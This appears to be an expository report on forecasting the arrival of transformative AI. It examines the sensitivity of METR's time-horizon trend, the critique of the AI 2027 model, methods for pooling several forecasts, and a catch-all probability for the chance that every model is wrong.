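In its 2025 announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR said that its results did not seem especially sensitive to its choice of tasks, AI systems or methods. A year later the results had become more sensitive, because the best systems could do nearly all of the tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so raised the time horizons of recent systems. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve.

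A system's horizon depends on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The original curve had to slope gently to fit a few surprising failures on very easy tasks, and with few long tasks to pull it down, it stayed above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply, and it crossed 50% sooner.

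The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the methods that METR considered reasonable. Most alternative methods lowered the estimates for recent systems, by up to 35%. Errors in the human completion times may also have inflated these estimates, because the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include some that only look long because a worker was slow or a guess was too high. To gauge this effect, METR added more error to the data and extrapolated from the change in the horizon to the case of no error. It estimated that removing the error would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about 25% to 40%, but the method is rough and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

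These large changes to the measurement shift the forecast date only modestly. Cutting the starting horizon by 35% delays the date by about six-tenths of a doubling, or two and a half months if each doubling takes four months.

METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a few tasks can strongly affect the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because this removed a few research tasks on which the system had scored high. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

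The choice of tasks can also change the speed of the trend, which has a much larger effect on distant dates. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 systems. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because older systems now looked weaker and newer ones stronger, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Over the 10.7 doublings needed to reach ten working years, that brings the date forward by a year. METR did not intend to measure anything different, but it thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

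Kwa and colleagues had already seen something similar when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems. The doubling time in 2024 was about 70 days on those problems and 143 days on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the time estimates for the easiest problems were too low, which would make the older systems look worse than they were and the trend look steeper.

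### Whether past data can identify the growth curve

METR's refits changed how it measures each system, but a forecast also depends on which curve is drawn through the measurements. Kwa and colleagues chose steady doubling because it fitted the data very well, while a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, fitted badly. They decided against more flexible curves because, with only 12 leading systems, an extra parameter could easily fit noise. They also pointed out that the early part of a curve that eventually levels off looks almost the same as steady doubling.

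An independent reanalysis of METR's data used Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst assigns starting probabilities to unknown quantities and updates them with evidence. It treated the tasks like exam questions, each with its own difficulty, because tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was about as difficult as a typical task almost five times as long. The analyst then compared four growth curves: steady doubling, two kinds of acceleration, and one that levels off.

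All four curves fitted the data about equally well. Each had a Brier score of 0.067, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and what happened, with zero being perfect. But the levelling-off curve almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three all eventually did. The analyst concluded that a forecaster's prior beliefs determine the forecast.

Thomas Kwa replied that METR also had data going back to 2019, which the alternatives did not seem to fit. When the analyst added the older systems, the four curves still scored about the same, although none of them fit a visible change of pace very well. Steady doubling is therefore still not the only curve the data support. It remains a sensible default for someone who wants as few assumptions as possible, but its good fit to the past is weak evidence that it will hold beyond the next year or two.

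The reanalysis also gives an example of how little the level of the horizon matters. A horizon at 80% success can defensibly be defined for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a task picked at random, and the two definitions gave horizons that differed about tenfold. Switching between them moved the final date by less than a year in one of the analyst's scenarios, which mixed the two accelerating curves. Replacing acceleration with steady doubling moved it by 1.7 years.

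### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes AI companies automating their own research. In March 2027 they develop a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Supporting documents presented two models of when it would arrive.

The simpler model extended METR's trend for the horizon at an 80% success rate. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took about 4.5 months to double the first time. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland set the endpoint at a horizon of ten years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. They gave a weight of 40% to 45% to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and most of the rest to steady doubling. The model then moved all the dates earlier, because AI that helps with research should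 speed up AI progress. The model used thousands of random draws to produce a distribution of dates.

The forecasters preferred their other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It began with the date when AI would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold and added time for each thing the tests left out, such as working on larger and messier software projects. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 or 2028, depending on the forecaster and the model.

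In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published a long critique, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Another reader had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 and a most likely date in 2026. The forecasters had drawn many inputs at random but fixed the reduction at 10%, so their simulation never tested one of the assumptions that mattered most.

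Titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it could reproduce the past. It implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI, when Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was between 3% and 30%. The central curves matched METR's earlier measurements poorly. A graph that the group had used to promote the forecast turned out not to come from the model at all. And although the documents fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. (Titotal at first accused them of leaving those dates out of the documents, then found them in a table and apologised.)

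The most general objection was that the data could support almost any forecast. Titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Each had three adjustable numbers and fitted closely, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six scenarios, each with some plausible reason for trusting or ignoring certain data points, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

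Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that several of these points were right, and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They agreed that the promotional graph did not represent the model. They also dropped an argument for acceleration that relied on companies releasing new systems sooner after training them. They accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. Lifland had already released a revised version that treated the 10% as uncertain. Its medians were 2029 and 2030, though it still gave a 25% to 40% chance by the end of 2027.

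The forecasters kept the accelerating curve, mainly because going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years should require fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. Titotal thought the opposite might hold for AI, because there are far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The forecasters also argued that a system able to do everything people can do would have no limit to its horizon, so growth must speed up at some stage. METR also finds this argument good, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is, and the forecast depends on both. The forecasters also defended including important factors for which they had no data, since leaving a factor out means assuming it has no effect. That is true, but it makes it essential to test a range of values for such a factor, and they had not done so for the 10% in the original model.

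In December 2025 the group replaced both models. The new model still uses METR's trend to estimate how capable AI must be to automate coding, but it also allows for slower growth in computing power and the number of researchers, and treats AI's effect on research in more detail. It forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. This shift came more from the group's revised modeling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding than from eight months of new evidence about AI.

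The new model is just as sensitive to the shape of the curve. One setting controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing this setting alone can move the date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing it. The group now lets visitors to its website change the settings and see how the forecast changes.

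In its 2026 updates, the group moved its forecasts back towards earlier dates, and Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is now mid-2028. The forecasters also adjust the model's output before stating their final views, so a change in those views may not come from the model.

### Errors that every version shares

A sensitivity analysis can only find an error if at least one version of the model does not contain it. Titotal's six stories led to very different dates, but as titotal pointed out, most of them assumed that the trend would continue for years and that time horizons are a sensible measure of progress towards a superhuman coder. If the measure is wrong, agreement between the stories would not be evidence for a date, and the spread of their dates would understate the uncertainty.

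METR's tasks are mostly software tasks that need no background knowledge of a project, no cooperation with other people, and no human to judge the result. METR describes a follow-up study in which horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Resampling METR's tasks thousands of times cannot reveal a gap like that, because every new sample consists of the same tasks in different proportions.

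The human completion times have a similar problem. If every task were half as long as METR believes, each horizon would halve but the trend would rise at the same rate. An error that grew with task length would change that rate too. METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. A systematic error in those estimates would affect every curve fitted to the newest systems.

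Kwa and colleagues checked for one shared error, that the trend might hold only for tidy tasks. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals, limited resources or a changing situation. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the tidier ones. This is evidence that the trend extends beyond tidy tasks, but only to mildly messy ones. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR would need new tasks to find out whether the trend holds for work that messy.

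## Combining the models into one forecast

After testing its models, the funder still has three forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. It may need just one, for example to decide what share of its budget to spend before 2030. It can pool the three, which means merging the probability forecasts into one with a stated formula. The funder has to choose the formula and each model's weight in it.

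### Pooling formulas

The simplest formula is a weighted average, which statisticians call the linear pool. For each period,

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the models' probabilities and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. With equal weights, the funder's probability for 2027–2030 is (50% + 15% + 5%) / 3, or 23%.

The main alternative is the normalised geometric mean. With equal weights, the forecaster multiplies the n probabilities for a period together and takes the nth root:

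G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The results for the different periods usually add up to less than 100%, so the forecaster divides each one by their total. For 2027–2030, the cube root of 0.50 × 0.15 × 0.05 is 0.155. The other two periods give 0.316 and 0.356, so the total is 0.827 and the rescaled probability for 2027–2030 is 0.155 / 0.827, or 19%. Some forecasters use the median for each period instead and rescale in the same way.

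| Formula | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 23% | 33% | 43% |
| Normalised geometric mean | 19% | 38% | 43% |
| Rescaled median | 17% | 39% | 44% |

(The first row adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

The average suits a funder who thinks that one of the models is right but does not know which. Each model's weight is then the chance that it is the right one. If Model A has a one-in-three chance of being right and puts the probability of arrival by 2030 at 50%, it adds about 17 percentage points to the combined probability, however low the other two forecasts are.

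The geometric mean suits someone who sees each model as a noisy estimate of the same underlying probability. For a yes-or-no question, it amounts to averaging the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that some researchers advocate it for forecasters who are well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time) and whose judgements are independent given the outcome. The funder can't check whether its models are well calibrated, and it already believes that Models A and B both depend on computing power, so their forecasts may not be independent in this sense.

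The choice of formula matters most when one model gives a probability near zero. Suppose Model C gave 0.1% for 2027–2030 instead of 5%, and the difference went to the years after 2040. The average for 2027–2030 would fall from 23% to 22%, but the geometric mean would fall from 19% to 6%. If Model C gave exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, even if the other models gave probabilities near 100%. Letting one model override the others in this way makes sense when there is a decisive reason to rule something out, but historical base rates provide no such reason. Nobody could use them to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, yet replacing 0.1% with 1% would double the geometric mean to 12%.

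The geometric mean also depends on how the forecaster divides the future into periods. If the funder merges the last two periods and asks only whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030, the geometric mean drops from 19% to 17%, while the average stays at 23%.

One argument for the geometric mean is that it handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose all three models agree that a test result is twice as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2030 as it is otherwise. The geometric mean rises to 32% whether the funder updates before or after pooling the models. The average gives 34% if the funder updates first and 38% if the funder pools first.

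A forecaster can average dates instead of probabilities. The funder's models have median dates of 2030, 2038 and, say, 2055, which average to 2041, but the averaged probabilities reach 50% during 2038. Averaging the dates at every percentile also produces a narrower forecast than averaging the probabilities, because it replaces three forecasts with one intermediate forecast. That is a drawback for the funder, whose models differ for reasons it cannot resolve.

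### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2036. The three median dates are then wrong by 6, 2 and 19 years, so their squared errors are 36, 4 and 361, which average 133.7. The average of the three dates, 2041, is wrong by 5 years, so its squared error is 25.

The gap between 133.7 and 25 is exactly the spread of the forecasts, meaning the average squared distance of each date from 2041. Those distances are 11, 3 and 14 years, so the spread is (121 + 9 + 196) / 3, or 108.7. In general,

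squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) credits this identity to Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby. It holds for any outcome, and it also applies to probabilities if the outcome is scored as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. Since the spread is never negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the models' average squared error.

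Averaging protects the funder from picking the worst model, but the average can still do worse than the best one. Here Model B was wrong by only 2 years, so a funder who had somehow known to trust it would have done better than by averaging. If the outcome had been 2042, the average would have been closer than any of the three models. If it had been 2060, the average would have been 19 years too early and Model C only 5.

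Increasing the spread doesn't necessarily make the combined forecast more accurate. If Model C's date were 2075 instead of 2055, the spread would rise from 108.7 to 384.2, but the squared error of the average would also rise, from 25 to 136, because the new date adds more to the average error than to the spread. As Douven points out, nobody can change the terms of the identity independently, so it can't show that a more varied set of models will be more accurate.

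### Learning the weights from data

Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool that gets its weights from data. The forecaster gives each model a prior probability of being true, then multiplies it by the model's fit, which is the probability that the model gave to the observed data:

weight of a model ∝ prior probability × probability of the data under the model

The forecaster then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, accept this method when one of the models on the list is true. They show that when none is true, the weights still converge, as data accumulate, on the single model closest to the truth by a standard measure.

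For example, suppose two models forecast whether an AI company will set a new record on some test in a given month. One gives a probability of 50% every month and the other gives 80%, but the company actually sets a record in 60% of months. If the two models start with equal weights, the first has 70% of the weight after ten months with six records, and more than 99.9% after a hundred months with sixty records. The combined forecast is then 50%, and more data won't bring it closer to the true 60%. The method has correctly identified the better model, but it gives the other almost no weight, even though giving it some would improve the forecast.

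Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate. The forecaster leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability each model gives to the missing one. After doing this for every observation, the forecaster finds the weights that maximise the average logarithm of the combined probability:

(1/n) × Σ log(w₁p₁ᵢ + w₂p₂ᵢ + … )

Here p₁ᵢ is the probability that the first model gave to observation i when fitted without that observation, and the sum runs over all n observations. In the example, stacking gives two-thirds of the weight to the 50% model and one-third to the 80% model, so the combined forecast is 60%, which is correct.

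Bayesian model averaging has another weakness that stacking mostly avoids. Each model needs a prior range for its parameters, and Yao and colleagues show that a seemingly harmless choice of range can largely determine the models' weights. If the data put a parameter between −1 and 1, widening its prior scale from 10 to 100 barely changes the model's predictions but cuts its weight relative to the other models about tenfold. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) cites earlier work in which stacking was more robust, possibly because it tests models on data not used to fit them.

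Stacking can still only mix the models it has. If records came in 30% of months, no mixture of 50% and 80% forecasts could match that rate. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, makes the same point about cases where the true distribution isn't a mixture of the candidate models.

### Why equal weights often win

Weights learned from data often fail to beat equal weights, even though they should. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a comparison by James Stock and Mark Watson in which the best weighting schemes often adjusted little or not at all to the data.

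The usual explanation for why equal weights can beat estimated ones is that the estimates are uncertain. Suppose two models have independent errors with typical sizes of 5 and 6 years. The best weights are 59% and 41%, but equal weights make the expected squared error only 3% larger. A forecaster who does not know the typical errors has to estimate them from past forecasts. If the errors follow a bell curve, weights estimated from fewer than about thirty past forecasts per model do worse, on average, than equal weights.

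Wang and colleagues report that Graham Elliott reached a similar general conclusion, that the possible gain from the best weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. Equal weights lose their advantage when one model is far better than the others or when there is a great deal of data. But *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two combinations of the same models need surprisingly different weights before their accuracy differs meaningfully.

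The funder can check this with its own numbers. It guessed earlier that the errors of Models A and B have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and 0.4 with Model C's. If the three models are equally accurate, the best weights are two-sevenths each for A and B and three-sevenths for C. These would cut the expected squared error of the average date by 1.4% compared with equal weights. But because the correlations are guesses, the funder has no reason to think that weights based on them would achieve that gain.

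### Weights for an event that has never happened

Stacking needs past outcomes, and transformative AI has none. Even repeated events can provide too few. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculate that it will take decades to millennia to tell whether probabilistic forecasts of American presidential elections are reliable.

The only direct evidence the funder can collect is that transformative AI has not arrived yet. Suppose it still has not arrived by the end of 2030. The probability of this was 50% under Model A, 85% under Model B and 95% under Model C. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian model averaging would then assign 22% to Model A, 37% to Model B and 41% to Model C. Four years of waiting would therefore reduce Model A's weight by only about a third, and by then the funder would have made most of the decisions for which it wanted the forecast.

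Results on nearer-term questions could fill the gap if the people or models that do well on them also forecast the distant future better. Two recent studies found little evidence that they do. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some experts on the threats and others "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risks by 2100.

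Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance.

Epoch AI also gives a reason why results like these may never settle the matter. Someone can expect general machine intelligence to take decades because they expect slow progress on tests, or because they think tests are a poor guide to useful work. A rapid rise in test scores counts against the first view but gives little reason to abandon the second. A funder who rewarded Model A for predicting next year's scores would be giving it credit for the part of its forecast that few people dispute, while the step from high scores to a changed society would remain in doubt.

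The funder therefore has to set the weights by judgement. If it doubles Model A's weight relative to the other two, the probability of arrival by 2030 becomes 30%. If it doubles Model C's weight instead, the probability is 19%. This range is much narrower than the models' own range of 5% to 50%, so the funder need not worry about small adjustments. But it should choose the weights before it calculates the result. Otherwise it could pick weights to produce any figure between 5% and 50%, including one that supports the grants it already wanted to make. The funder has no strong reason to favour one model, so it keeps the weights equal.

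### How accurate combined forecasts have been

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides unusually good evidence, because it collected forecasts before the outcomes were known and combined them every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of deaths in the United States over 79 weeks and 55 locations. These included the Hub's combined forecast and a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal this week's.

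Each forecast's score penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. Lower scores are better, and the baseline's score is set to 1. The combined forecast scored 0.61, only slightly better than the best single model's 0.63, but nobody knew in advance which model would be best. Nine of the 26 others did no better than the baseline, and the worst scored 3.17.

The combined forecast rarely ranked first, and did so less often than any other model, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. Its formula was simple. The Hub began by averaging all the models' forecasts at each percentile with equal weights, and switched to the median after seven weeks. Cramer and colleagues report that more complex methods were modestly more accurate but less consistent.

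The combined forecast did worst when the trend changed. The models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling, so averaging could not cancel the error. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. This is a bad sign for forecasts of transformative AI, because many people disagree about whether the trend will change.

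In 2018, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues organised the M4 competition, which tested business and economic forecasting methods on 100,000 series of past data. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations. The runner-up used machine learning to set the weights in its combination, so learned weights can do very well when there are thousands of examples. The winner, which merged a statistical method and a neural network into one model, was about 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, a plain average of three standard methods.

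The results for AI itself are mixed. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and averaging can't correct that error if all the forecasts are too low.

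The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis did better at predicting AI systems' test scores. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were also close on RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning tasks. But their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate) by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They underestimated revenue even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

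### Language models that make the same mistakes

A funder can now get forecasts cheaply from several language models, but averaging them may add little because the models' errors are correlated. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Under the formula for counting independent models, three models with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent models.

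That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the probability minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Some of the 0.77 correlation must therefore come from questions that were hard to predict. But all three models also made the same mistake of overestimating how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

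Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested how best to choose among models like these. They took 113 questions from a 2025 tournament and tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. The best set included four different models. Grok 4, from xAI, was only third in accuracy on its own, but excluding it lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the best set on the same questions, so the exact gains may not carry over to new ones.

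Douven found a larger benefit from learned weights. He asked 15 language models without internet access 94 questions whose answers became known only after all the models' training data ended. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A logistic regression that learned its weights from 160 older questions scored 0.241. It gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others' than to models that were accurate on their own.

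Much of that gain may have come from making the forecasts less confident. Douven found that a formula using only two of the models did almost as well, with a score of 0.243. The formula applies σ, the function METR uses in its time-horizon curve, to the difference between the two models' probabilities. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so the formula can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%. Avoiding confident mistakes is a real improvement, but it is different from finding information hidden in the models' combined forecasts. The regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its overall gain came from large margins on fewer than half of them.

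### Pushing the average towards the extremes

Some forecasters "extremise" a pooled probability, which means moving it further from 50%. Suppose an event starts out as an even bet, and three people each conclude from separate evidence that its probability is 70%. Averaging gives 70%, which is too low because each person has evidence the others lack. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all three together multiply them by nearly 13, which makes the probability 93%. If all three had read the same report, the right answer would still be 70%.

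A common way to do this is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor a:

log-odds of P = a × average log-odds

When a = 1, this is the geometric mean for a yes-or-no question, and larger values of a push the result towards 0% or 100%. Forecasters with plenty of resolved questions can choose the value of a that would have worked best on those questions.

Extremising makes a combined forecast less accurate when the forecasters share evidence or are already too confident. The log-odds average is already usually more extreme than the plain average, and it did worse in Douven's experiment. For the ten larger models that he accessed through the companies' servers, the plain average scored 0.312 and the log-odds average 0.360 (lower is better). Extremising those forecasts would have further increased the penalty for confident mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues instead kept their combined forecasts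 between 5% and 95%.

Extremising has a less obvious effect on a forecast of dates. The log-odds average gives the funder a 17% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 59% chance by 2040. With a = 1.5, these become 9% and 63%. The funder would become more confident both that transformative AI will not arrive by 2030 and that it will arrive by 2040. The chance of arrival between 2031 and 2040 would rise from 41% to 54%, although no model gives that period more than 45%.

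That extra confidence would be justified only if each model drew on separate evidence. The funder estimated the average correlation between its models' errors at 0.5, and it has no resolved forecasts to help it choose a value for *a*. It therefore does not adjust the plain average of 23%, 33% and 43% before allowing for the chance that all three models are wrong.

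## Allowing for the chance that all the models are wrong

By averaging 23%, 33% and 43%, the funder assumes that at least one of its three models is adequate. Averaging does not protect against a mistake that all three share. The EA Forum's *Model uncertainty* describes how many investors before the financial crisis of 2007 relied on models that assumed economic stability. Averaging several such models would not have made an investor any safer.

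A forecaster can set aside some probability, called the catch-all, for the case that none of the listed models is adequate. The forecaster has to judge how large the catch-all should be and what is likely to happen if the models are all wrong.

### What a calculated probability leaves out

The reasoning behind the catch-all comes from the study of catastrophic risks. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a hypothetical scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. It doesn't include the chance that the argument has an unnoticed flaw, and no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself flawed.

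Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. This is the only one of the four terms on the right that the report supplies. Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that its chance of being flawed is one in a thousand. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, with a chance of one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the explanation would almost certainly be a flaw in the argument and not a one-in-a-billion accident.

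Nearly all of that result comes from two numbers that nobody calculated: the chance that the argument is flawed, and P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if it is. Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have very little idea of the second number, so they ask how low it would have to be for a risk to be acceptable. Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that critics feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, with 6.5 billion people at risk, the product of the two numbers must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought such a low figure needed its own argument.

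### Errors of theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. By theory, Ord and colleagues mean general background knowledge, such as Newtonian mechanics or the accepted methods of a field. A model applies the theory to a particular problem, for example by settling which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation gets a number out of the model. If calculation mistakes are unrelated to the other errors, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

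P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, and C means that the calculation is correct.

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory omitted the heat from radioactive decay inside the planet, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the decay of one form of lithium, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

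Neither model uncertainty nor parameter uncertainty covers this last kind of accident. A forecaster can vary every input and try several equations without discovering that the code converts units wrongly.

The chance of a mistake in an analysis can be far larger than a one-in-a-billion risk that the analysis estimates. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but an analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of its statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps in an argument. One safety analysis for an earlier American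 collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

None of this evidence shows how often an error reverses a conclusion, and most rounding mistakes surely don't. That earlier collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a serious gap in its safety argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been around to observe it. After they corrected for this, the estimated risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion held.

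The black-hole debate had a similar history. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. A 2008 paper made a new argument for safety, based partly on observations of white dwarf stars. Johnson, a legal scholar, writes that this pattern could suggest the researchers were working towards the answer they wanted.

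Two safety arguments thus failed within five years, which suggests a failure rate far above one in a thousand. But each time, physicists reached the same conclusion by a different argument. If a flawed argument often has a true conclusion, then P(X | not A) should be close to the probability a sensible person would have given X without the argument. That probability is not small for the arrival of transformative AI, though it might be very small for a planet-destroying black hole.

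### Whether doubt raises the estimate, and whether it ever stops

Doubt about an argument could lower a probability as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so doubt will nearly always raise it. Likewise, doubt about an argument for 99.9999% certainty will nearly always lower that figure. For an estimate in the middle of the range, the direction depends on what the forecaster would believe without the argument.

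Another worry is that the doubt never ends, since any supporting argument could also be flawed. Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt always remains, but a second, independent argument reduces it. Suppose the second argument, like the first, puts the catastrophe at one in a billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so the overall probability of catastrophe falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The size of this drop depends on the arguments being independent. If a flaw in the first made a flaw in the second 10% likely, the overall probability would be about one in ten million, about fifty times higher.

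The reasoning also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its argument is wrong and that people should accept a one-in-a-billion estimate as it stands. If the probability should be one in a million in the remaining 10% of cases, the overall probability is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

### A catch-all for the funder's models

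The funder sets aside 20% for the case that all three of its models are inadequate. Present methods might be unable to reach transformative AI, as Yann LeCun argues, or a war or worldwide ban might delay it for decades. Somebody might also find a method that needs far less computing power than anyone expects. Some of these possibilities would mean late arrival and one would mean early arrival, so the funder spreads the 20% widely, putting a quarter of it on 2027–2030, a quarter on 2031–2040, and half on the years after 2040.

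For the first period, the new forecast is 0.8 × 23.3% + 0.2 × 25%, or 24%.

| Forecast | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three models | 23% | 33% | 43% |
| The same with a 20% catch-all | 24% | 32% | 45% |
| Model C alone | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Model C with a 30% chance of being wrong | 11% | 22% | 68% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.)

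The average hardly moves, because three models that disagree already give a spread much like the catch-all's. A funder who had relied on Model C alone would see a much larger change. If the funder gave that model a 30% chance of being wrong and used the catch-all for that 30%, the probability of arrival by 2030 would rise from 5% to 11%. If Model C had put the probability at 0.1%, the same adjustment would have raised it to 7.6%, a factor of 76. A claim that something is nearly impossible depends heavily on its argument being sound, so allowing for error changes it the most.

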